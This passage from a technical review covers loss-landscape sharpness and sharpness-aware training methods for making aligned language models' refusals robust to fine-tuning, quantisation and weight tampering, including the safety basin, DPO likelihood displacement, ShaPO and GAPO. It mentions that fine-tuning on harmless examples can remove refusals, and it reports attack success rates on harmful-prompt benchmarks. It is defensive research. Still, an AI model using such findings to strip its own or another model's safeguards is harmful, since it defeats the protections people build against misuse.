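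Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has a much larger set of symmetries. In its basic form, it uses the query matrix $G$ and the key matrix $H$ only through their product $GH^\top$. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$(GC^{-1})(HC^\top)^\top = GH^\top,$$

so one can mix the columns of both matrices together as well as rescale them. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that in a single attention layer with square matrices, these two symmetries make half of the parameter space redundant. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, study the space of functionally distinct models that remains after removing such symmetries from each attention head. Models with rotary position embeddings, including Llama, have fewer query–key symmetries,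 because a rotation that depends on the tokens' positions comes between the two matrices.

LoRA modules have this symmetry too, since only the product $BA$ affects the outputs. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but can greatly change a score computed by perturbing $A$ and $B$. Two developers with functionally identical LoRA modules could therefore report different fragile examples.

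### Scaling the perturbation to each weight

Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the change in each weight relative to that weight's size. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give its constraint and solution as

$$\|T^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho,\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(|w|+\eta),\qquad \hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T^2g}{\|Tg\|_2}$$

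where $\eta$ is a small constant for numerical stability. To first order, the quantity of interest changes by $\rho\|Tg\|_2$. In the two-weight model with $\eta=0$, $Tg$ is (1, 1) for both sets of weights, so the fall at a radius of 0.05 is 0.071 in each case. In the two-example network, the adaptive scores are the same before and after rescaling, and B is always more fragile.

The constant $\eta$ weakens this protection when weights are small. Ueno and colleagues use 0.01 for image classifiers and describe that value as standard. For a language-model weight of 0.02, it adds half the weight's size to the allowance, making it 0.03. Multiplying the weight by 10 then multiplies the allowance by only 7, to 0.21. A developer who scores a language model this way should use a much smaller constant.

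The adaptive radius also means something different from the ordinary one. If every weight had size 0.02 and $\eta$ were zero, an adaptive radius of 0.05 would allow a perturbation of ordinary length 0.001 at most. Matching an ordinary radius of 0.05 would take an adaptive radius of 2.5. Ueno and colleagues start from an adaptive radius of 0.5.

ASAM doesn't handle symmetries that mix weights, such as those in attention. Suppose $G$ and $H$ are both the row (1, 0), so their product is 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the product unchanged. The length of the ordinary gradient stays at 1.41, but the adaptive length $\|Tg\|_2$ falls from 1.41 to 1.00. ASAM therefore removes the dependence on scaling but adds a dependence on rotation that the ordinary score doesn't have.

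It also breaks down at the start of LoRA training. $B$ is zero then, so the gradient of $A$ is zero, and ASAM leaves weights that are zero unchanged. Without $\eta$, every entry of $Tg$ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

Other normalisations handle only some symmetries. The 2020 work on adversarial weight perturbation limited each layer's change to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, which accounts for rescaling of whole layers but not of single units. Yue and colleagues describe Fisher SAM, which measures a perturbation by $\sqrt{\epsilon^\top \mathrm{diag}(F)\,\epsilon}$, where the diagonal entries of $F$ are average squared gradients. Rescaling a weight doesn't affect this measure, because the weight's entry in $F$ changes by exactly the amount needed to compensate. The measure still changes when a symmetry mixes weights, because it uses only the diagonal of $F$.

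### Removing the symmetries

Da Silva and colleagues treat all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. Their measure, geodesic sharpness, excludes movement between these equivalent settings and measures the remaining movement in a way that doesn't depend on which of them the model uses.

In the two-weight model, raising $w_1$ by 1% and lowering $w_2$ by 1% leaves the product almost unchanged, so the method excludes that direction. It perturbs both weights by the same percentage. One of its two measures of length is

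$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2w_2^2+\epsilon_2^2w_1^2}$$

Increasing both weights by 10% changes (1, 1) by (0.1, 0.1) and (10, 0.1) by (1, 0.01). This formula gives both changes a length of 0.14.

The perturbation also follows a curved path, the equivalent of a straight line in the new geometry. With the other measure of length, for example, a perturbation multiplies each weight by $e^{0.1}$ where a straight line would multiply it by 1.1. Ignoring the curvature yields the existing adaptive measures. Da Silva and colleagues report that including the curvature was crucial for finding a correlation with generalisation in transformers. They know of no exact formula for the path in attention layers, so they approximate it to second order.

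This approach handles the mixing symmetry of attention, but more than one measure of length respects that symmetry, and different measures can give different scores. Some symmetries may also take too much computation to remove. Da Silva and colleagues tested the approach on average batch loss, so its value for ranking individual training examples is unknown.

### Whether flatness predicts generalisation

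The evidence on whether flatter models generalise better has been mixed for years. According to da Silva and colleagues, measures that account for rescaling predict generalisation quite well for convolutional networks, an older type of image model, and on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. They tend to fail to do so for transformers and on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that adaptive sharpness behaved less consistently in transformers than in other architectures.

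Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the unhandled symmetries were to blame. They compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error, in three sets of models:

- 50 toy linear networks, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. They trained these almost perfectly, so they used the test loss as the gap.
- 72 vision transformers that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
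- 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI, a task that asks how one sentence relates logically to another.

For the transformers, they computed sharpness on batches of training examples and averaged the results. The table gives Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models in a set. It is 1 if the sharper model always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if the pairs are evenly split.

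| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first measure of length | Geodesic, second measure of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| Vision transformers | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Removing the symmetries strengthened the correlation in every set, but its direction still varied. The sharper model had the larger generalisation gap in up to 69% of BERT pairs but the smaller gap in about 85% of vision transformer pairs, contrary to the usual theory. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that this variation limits the measure's use as a predictor until someone explains it. A developer therefore can't tell from flatness alone which of two models will do better on new data.

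The BERT result is the most relevant to language models. With 35 models, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 if sharpness and the gap were unrelated, so 0.38 is unlikely to be chance and 0.06 is indistinguishable from zero. But the models came from earlier research on BERT models with similar test scores, so the correlation probably concerns small differences in the gap. BERT is also a small, older model, and its task here was classification, so the result may not carry over to chat models or preference training.

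These correlations don't show that flatness affects generalisation, because the learning rate and the length of training, for example, can affect both. SAM's accuracy gains are stronger evidence because researchers changed the training method directly. But SAM changes more than flatness, as Baek and colleagues' results on the Jacobian show, and flatness and accuracy did not improve together in Aizawa and Hayashi's experiments.

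Even if flatter models reliably generalise better, a model's fragile training examples might be no more likely than its stable ones to be mislabelled, or to resemble test questions that the model gets wrong. To test for a link between fragility and generalisation, a developer could group held-out examples by whether they more closely resemble fragile or stable training examples, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups.

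### Comparing scores in practice

Raw scores are comparable only within one checkpoint. If the median fall in margin is 0.02 in one model and 0.05 in another, the difference could come only from how each model's weights are scaled. An example's rank, such as whether it is in the most fragile fifth, is a safer way to follow it through training or between models. Differences in overall scale don't affect ranks, but rescaling part of a model can still reorder examples.

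A published score should come with the radius, the method of normalisation (including any $\eta$) and a list of the weights that could move. Ueno and colleagues' work on pruning, which permanently sets some weights to zero, shows why the list matters. If 90% of the weights are frozen at zero and the radius stays the same, the average change across all the weights falls to about 32% of what it was. They therefore multiply the radius by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the pruned fraction, which is about 3.2 in this case. But even without this correction, each weight that can still move moves about 3.2 times as far as it did before pruning, and the correction raises that to about 10 times. The right radius depends on whether the developer wants to keep constant the average change across all the weights or the change in each weight that can move. The same problem arises when comparing a full-model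 perturbation with one limited to a few layers, or a small model with a large one.

The developer should also check that the ranking stays the same when the radius changes. To first order, a new radius multiplies every score by the same factor, so only curvature and higher-order effects can reorder the examples. Suppose one pair's margin falls at a rate of 1.0 along the perturbation with no curvature, and another's falls at a rate of 0.9 with a curvature of −8. At a radius of 0.01, the margins fall by 0.0100 and 0.0094. At 0.05, they fall by 0.050 and 0.055, so the order reverses. GAPO's radius ablation compared the win rates of trained models, which doesn't show whether the ranking of pairs stayed the same.

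Changing the normalisation is a harder test because it can reorder examples even at a very small radius. A developer can score the same examples with ordinary and adaptive perturbations, choosing radii that give a similar average fall, and compare the most fragile fifth from each ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, these groups would share about 20% of their examples. The highest overlap to expect is roughly that between two runs of the same method using gradients from different random samples.

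A more direct test rescales the model without changing its function, then scores the examples again. In each attention layer, the test multiplies the value matrix and any value bias by 2 and divides the output matrix by 2. Scaling by a power of two avoids rounding errors in ordinary floating-point formats, so the outputs should stay the same unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. If many examples enter or leave the most fragile fifth, the ranking depends heavily on how the weights happen to be scaled.

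When the rankings disagree, which one to use depends on what the scores are for. To predict damage from later fine-tuning, a developer can score the model with its actual weights, fine-tune it, and see which ranking best matches the examples that got worse. To find wrong labels, the developer can check which ranking catches more of the labels deliberately flipped in the validation procedure.

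## Sensitivity to weight changes and the robustness of aligned models

Fine-tuning, rounding and deliberate tampering all change the weights of an aligned model. Whether the model still refuses dangerous requests afterwards depends on how much a measure for the whole model, such as its average loss on safety examples, worsens when the weights change. The direction of the change matters as well as its size.

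Late in training, the gradient of the average loss is usually small, so the rise in loss depends mostly on curvature. If the weights move by $\Delta$, then

$$L(w+\Delta)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta=\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|_2^2\,\kappa$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\kappa=\Delta^\top H\Delta/\|\Delta\|_2^2$ is the curvature along the path. Worst-case sensitivity uses the largest $\kappa$ in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Random sensitivity uses the average $\kappa$ over all directions, which is the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) divided by the number of weights. Directional sensitivity uses $\kappa$ along one particular path, such as the one from a model's weights before fine-tuning to its weights afterwards.

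The three can differ greatly. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in all the others, and the weights move a distance of 0.1.

| Direction of the move | Curvature | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 100 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuning path with a cosine of 0.3 to the worst direction | 9.1 | 0.045 |
| Random, on average | 0.2 | 0.001 |

In this model, a move in the worst direction does as much damage as a random move 22 times as long.

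### The safety basin

In an early study, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations of increasing size to the weights of open aligned models and checked whether they still refused harmful requests. Safety hardly changed near the original weights, then collapsed beyond a certain distance. They call the stable region the safety basin. They first detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, but the basin had a similar shape when they used a classifier to judge the answers, and when they switched to prompts covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

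Later results show why a basin in random directions is limited evidence of robustness. In a large model, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so random perturbations hardly test the directions that remove refusals. Guo and colleagues found such a direction by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. To compare fine-tuning with random changes, a developer can fine-tune a model and measure how far each layer moved. The developer can then move each layer of the original model the same distance in a random direction. If the model refuses much less often after fine-tuning than after the random move, the drop in refusals is due to the direction of the change rather than its size.

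### Sensitivity along the fine-tuning path

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining (the initial training on general text) can make a model worse after instruction tuning or training on images and text. They attribute the effect to progressive sensitivity, meaning that later updates damage a model more the longer it was pretrained. They also derived the effect in a simple linear model.

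In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining models to flatter minima prevents forgetting. They pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. They then fine-tuned the models on code, mathematics, instructions or text about music, and measured forgetting as the resulting rise in loss on the pretraining data. Stronger fine-tuning generally causes more forgetting, so they tried many learning rates and compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

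After the longest pretraining, fine-tuning the 60-million-weight model on code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, which suggests that the advantage didn't arise simply because SAM slowed learning and so acted like shorter pretraining.

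Watts and colleagues also measured directional sensitivity, the curvature of the pretraining loss along the weight change that fine-tuning on code produced in the 60-million-weight models. This curvature rose with longer pretraining, consistent with the explanation Springer and colleagues had proposed. With SAM, it rose more slowly and stayed lower throughout. The two papers share three authors, so this is not an independent replication.

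The measured curvature along the fine-tuning path also fell steadily as the peak learning rate in pretraining increased. In theory, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends to hold the largest Hessian eigenvalue near $2/\eta$, because steps overshoot in directions of higher curvature. A tenfold increase in the learning rate would therefore lower this limit tenfold. The limit applies to the direction of highest curvature, so it doesn't guarantee low curvature along the fine-tuning path.

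The measurements support the curvature explanation but don't fully establish it. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and its error was larger for AdamW and for longer pretraining, the conditions under which SAM helps most. Each base model also takes its own path during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening this path rather than shortening it. But lower curvature doesn't rule out a shorter path, so supporting this conclusion also requires comparing how far the models move.

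The settings that best preserved a model's abilities differed from those that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, a phase called annealing. Annealing for 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing for 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting. Higher peak learning rates and SAM also reduced the damage from random noise and from rounding the weights to four bits. After pretraining on 24 billion tokens, rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM.

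Watts and colleagues did not give AdamW extra training to match SAM's extra computation. On the code task, extra training would probably not have helped, because longer pretraining made the AdamW models forget more. Using SAM only during the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation.

They tested this late use of SAM on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After 50 billion more tokens, the model's average benchmark score was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. SAM reduced the benchmark performance lost after fine-tuning by 31% and 22% on two mathematics datasets and by 35% on an instruction dataset. They conclude that SAM did not reduce forgetting on the music dataset, although earlier in the paper they claim greater robustness on all four datasets.

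SAM also reduced the damage from four-bit rounding in this model by 40%, but most of the reduction came from one benchmark, GSM8K. Rounding lowered the AdamW model's GSM8K score from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model's from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM reduced the damage by about 17%. The published configuration lists a single seed, so the GSM8K result needs repeating.

None of these experiments measured refusals. Chat models mostly learn to refuse after pretraining, and a flat loss on general text does not imply a flat loss on safety examples. VAA addresses this problem more directly because it perturbs the weights while training on safety examples. Watts and colleagues leave preference training and reinforcement learning to future work.

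### How DPO can make preferred responses less likely

High curvature can harm a model during preference training, before any later fine-tuning. DPO rewards a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and this margin can grow while both become less probable. Researchers call the fall in the preferred response's probability the squeezing effect, or likelihood displacement. If the preferred responses are refusals, the model may refuse less often.

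Suppose a model gives the preferred response to a prompt a probability of 0.200, the rejected response 0.100, and a third response, which is not in the training data, 0.700. A single large step that only pushes down the rejected response can change these to 0.144, 0.024 and 0.832. The preferred response is now six times as probable as the rejected one, up from twice, but its own probability has fallen. This happens because the step raises the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the other responses in proportion to their current probabilities. The third response was already the most probable, so its logit rises the most and it gains probability from both of the others.

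DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response, which works against this effect. But in a language model, the two pushes act on different tokens in different contexts, so they don't necessarily cancel.

Luo and colleagues analysed the downward push in a simple classifier with fixed input features. They split the difference between the model's probabilities and the target into components along the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian with respect to the logits. At each step, the component with curvature $\lambda_k$ is multiplied by approximately

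$$1+a\lambda_k\ \text{ without SAM},\qquad 1+a(\lambda_k-b\lambda_k^2)\ \text{ with SAM}$$

where $a$ depends on the learning rate and $b$ on the radius. The high-curvature components grow fastest, and SAM slows them most. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.5$, SAM cuts the growth of a component with curvature 0.4 from 4.0% to 3.2% per step. With curvature 0.1, growth falls only from 1.00% to 0.95%.

Someone implementing the method could get the sign of the radius wrong. The derivation treats the downward push as training with a negative learning rate, in which case SAM helps only if the radius is also negative. Ordinary DPO code uses a positive learning rate and puts the minus sign in the loss, so the radius must be positive there.

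The practical method perturbs only the output layer, which contains 4.64% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral-7B. It can calculate the perturbation from that layer's inputs without a second pass through the whole network. On Pythia, the method added 2–3% to the training time, whereas ordinary SAM nearly doubled the time per step and ran out of memory on the researchers' two A100 GPUs.

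When Luo and colleagues tracked probabilities during training in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the results matched the analysis. SAM raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall of rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining. It also improved DPO's scores:

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with output-layer SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue: win rate against the preferred responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
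| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: win rate against the preferred responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, refusals of harmful test prompts | 70.8% | 75.4% |

Tuning might explain part of these gains, because Luo and colleagues tried three radii for SAM but kept DPO's recommended settings. On the dialogue and summary tasks, SAM beat DPO on all four reported win rates only with the middle radius, 0.0001. With a radius of 0.001, the win rate for summaries fell to 29.9%. Training time was almost equal, so it can't explain the gains.

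In the trained Mistral model, SAM lowered the trace of the full Hessian, a measure of curvature, by 11% and that of the logit Hessian by 5%. The trace reflects sensitivity to random weight changes, so these figures don't measure how the model would respond to the worst weight change or to later fine-tuning.

The refusal result is encouraging but is based on few prompts. Gemma refused 72.3% of the test prompts before preference training, so DPO made it slightly less safe and SAM reversed the loss. All the published test rates are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test set of 65 prompts. In that case, SAM produced three more refusals than DPO. SAM's gain was larger with CHES, which removes training pairs likely to cause the squeezing effect. With both, the refusal rate rose from 78.5% to 87.7%, which would be six more refusals.

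### Perturbing only safety-related neurons

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sharpness-aware Preference Optimization (ShaPO), which also perturbs a small part of the model, but one chosen for its connection to safety.

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal state at its last layer.
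2. Compare the probe's direction with each neuron's value vector, which is what the neuron adds to the internal state when active. Select the 1% of neurons that match best.
3. Shift only the selected weights, in the direction that most increases the preference loss.
4. Calculate the gradient at the shifted weights and use it to update the whole model.

ShaPO uses this perturbed update on every fifth training step. Yang and colleagues argue that perturbing all the weights would also constrain those unrelated to safety, which the model may need for unfamiliar prompts. In their preliminary test, fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen with the probe, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss. It is less clear what the probe detects. In one Llama model, nine of the 20 tokens closest to the probe's direction were swear words or sexual slang. In Qwen2.5-7B, many were unrelated fragments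 of code and text.

The most direct test of selective perturbation used plain DPO on Llama-3-8B. The table shows attack success rates according to one of the two safety judges. The unfamiliar prompts come from four benchmarks not used for training.

| Weights perturbed | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.57% | 28.78% |
| Random selection | 26.89% | 28.56% |
| All | 25.56% | 26.83% |
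| Selected by the probe | 27.32% | 26.31% |

Selective perturbation lowered the rate on unfamiliar prompts by 2.5 points, only half a point more than perturbing all the weights did. On familiar prompts, it did slightly worse than plain DPO. Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so these results are weak evidence for choosing the neurons with a probe.

ShaPO's headline results are much better, mainly because they start from a stronger loss. On the unfamiliar prompts, replacing DPO with Dr.DPO cut the attack success rate from 28.78% to 3.72%. Adding a reward model lowered it to 2.25%, and then adding the perturbation lowered it to 1.30%. The perturbation prevented about two-fifths of the remaining successful attacks, but contributed less than 4% of the total improvement over DPO.

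The gain was larger in the smallest model, Pythia-2.8B, where the average rate across the unfamiliar benchmarks and both judges was 23.9% with Dr.DPO and 7.7% with the version of ShaPO that has no reward model. That version appears to build on Dr.DPO, since its main scores are far better than those of the perturbed DPO model in the table.

Yang and colleagues tested noisy preferences by flipping up to 40% of the training labels in Pythia-2.8B and a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Both versions of ShaPO kept higher win rates than the other methods at every flip rate, and the version with a reward model did best. But that version's resistance to flips is built into its loss:

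$$-\big[t\log p+(1-t)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the first response being better, and $t$ is the reward model's estimate of the same probability. Swapping the responses changes $p$ to $1-p$ and $t$ to $1-t$, which leaves the loss unchanged. A flipped label therefore has no effect on this loss, with or without a weight perturbation. The reward model was also trained on data from the same dataset family as the training and test prompts. The version without a reward model is the better test of whether perturbation helps with noisy labels.

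The researchers also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue in Llama-3-8B. It was 25.2 before preference training, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. Win rates rose in the same order, but the four models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show that flatness caused the improvement. Most of the drop in curvature also came from methods that don't perturb the weights.

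ShaPO took 89 minutes to train the 8-billion-weight model, compared with 46 for DPO. Much of the extra time may be avoidable, because the published pseudocode calculates a perturbation on every step but uses it only on every fifth. Calculating it only when needed should reduce the overhead to about 20%.

### GAPO's curvature measurement

Cho and colleagues measured the curvature of models trained with GAPO and two other methods, using 1,000 training examples.

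| Curvature measure | GAPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 145.1 | 158.8 | 149.6 |
| Average of the five largest | 94.9 | 98.9 | 103.4 |
| Most negative eigenvalue | −81.4 | −106.9 | −143.1 |

GAPO's largest eigenvalue is 3% below DPO's and 9% below SimPO's. To save computation, Cho and colleagues measured only the output layer, and they caution that the result does not establish robustness of the full model. The largest eigenvalue for one layer is a lower bound on the largest for the whole model. For example, a model with a value of 145 in the output layer and 300 in an earlier layer would look flatter in this test than a model with 159 and 200, but it could be sharper overall. In GAPO's ablation, perturbing the full model worked better than perturbing only the output layer, which suggests that the earlier layers matter.

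The differences are also small, and the table has no measure of variation between training runs. Lower curvature does not correspond to better benchmark scores here either. DPO's largest eigenvalue is below SimPO's, yet SimPO has the higher length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score on all four models that Cho and colleagues tested. The rescaling objection also applies, although it is less serious for models that start from the same weights.

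### From weight changes to hostile prompts

The experiments differ in what they measured and in how fairly they compared methods.

| Method | Model sizes | Sensitivity measured | Extra training time | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware pretraining | 20M–150M and 1B | Along the fine-tuning path, at 60M | About 100%, or 10% if used only late | One seed listed at 1B |
| Output-layer SAM for DPO | 2B–7B in the main tests | Average curvature, at 7B | 2–3% | Single scores in the main tables |
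| ShaPO without a reward model | 2.8B–8B | Worst-case curvature, at 8B | 31–93% | None reported |
| GAPO | 7B–9B in the main tests | Worst-case curvature of the output layer | About 100% | Three seeds for one benchmark comparison |

These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. According to Watts and colleagues, the standard recipe for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 is AdamW with settings chosen for low pretraining loss, so sharpness-aware pretraining would depart from that recipe.

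Tolerance of weight changes has only a limited mathematical connection to tolerance of hostile prompts. Suppose a layer multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$ has the same effect on the layer's output as changing the weights by

$$E=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2},\qquad \|E\|=\frac{\|W\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

A model that tolerates every weight change up to some radius therefore also tolerates small enough changes to that input. But a hostile prompt replaces whole words, so the equivalent weight change may be far larger than the training radius. If $x$ has length 10 and the layer's output changes by 5, the equivalent weight change has length 0.5, ten times a typical radius of 0.05. ShaPO's theoretical safety margin has the same limitation, because it describes only how far the weights can move before the loss crosses a threshold and does not cover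 changes to the prompt.

The evidence on hostile prompts is mixed. HarmBench contains prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and the published rates are consistent with 200 prompts. On Llama-3-8B, one judge found four harmful answers from the Dr.DPO model and one from each ShaPO model, a difference that could easily be chance. On Pythia-2.8B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.5% with Dr.DPO to 10.5% with the version of ShaPO that uses no reward model. The choice of prompts can't explain a difference that large, but it could still vary between training runs.

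Fixed prompts also don't show how well a model resists someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works. A stronger test would run the same automated prompt search against models trained with and without weight perturbation, using several seeds and equal training time. It should also include harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.
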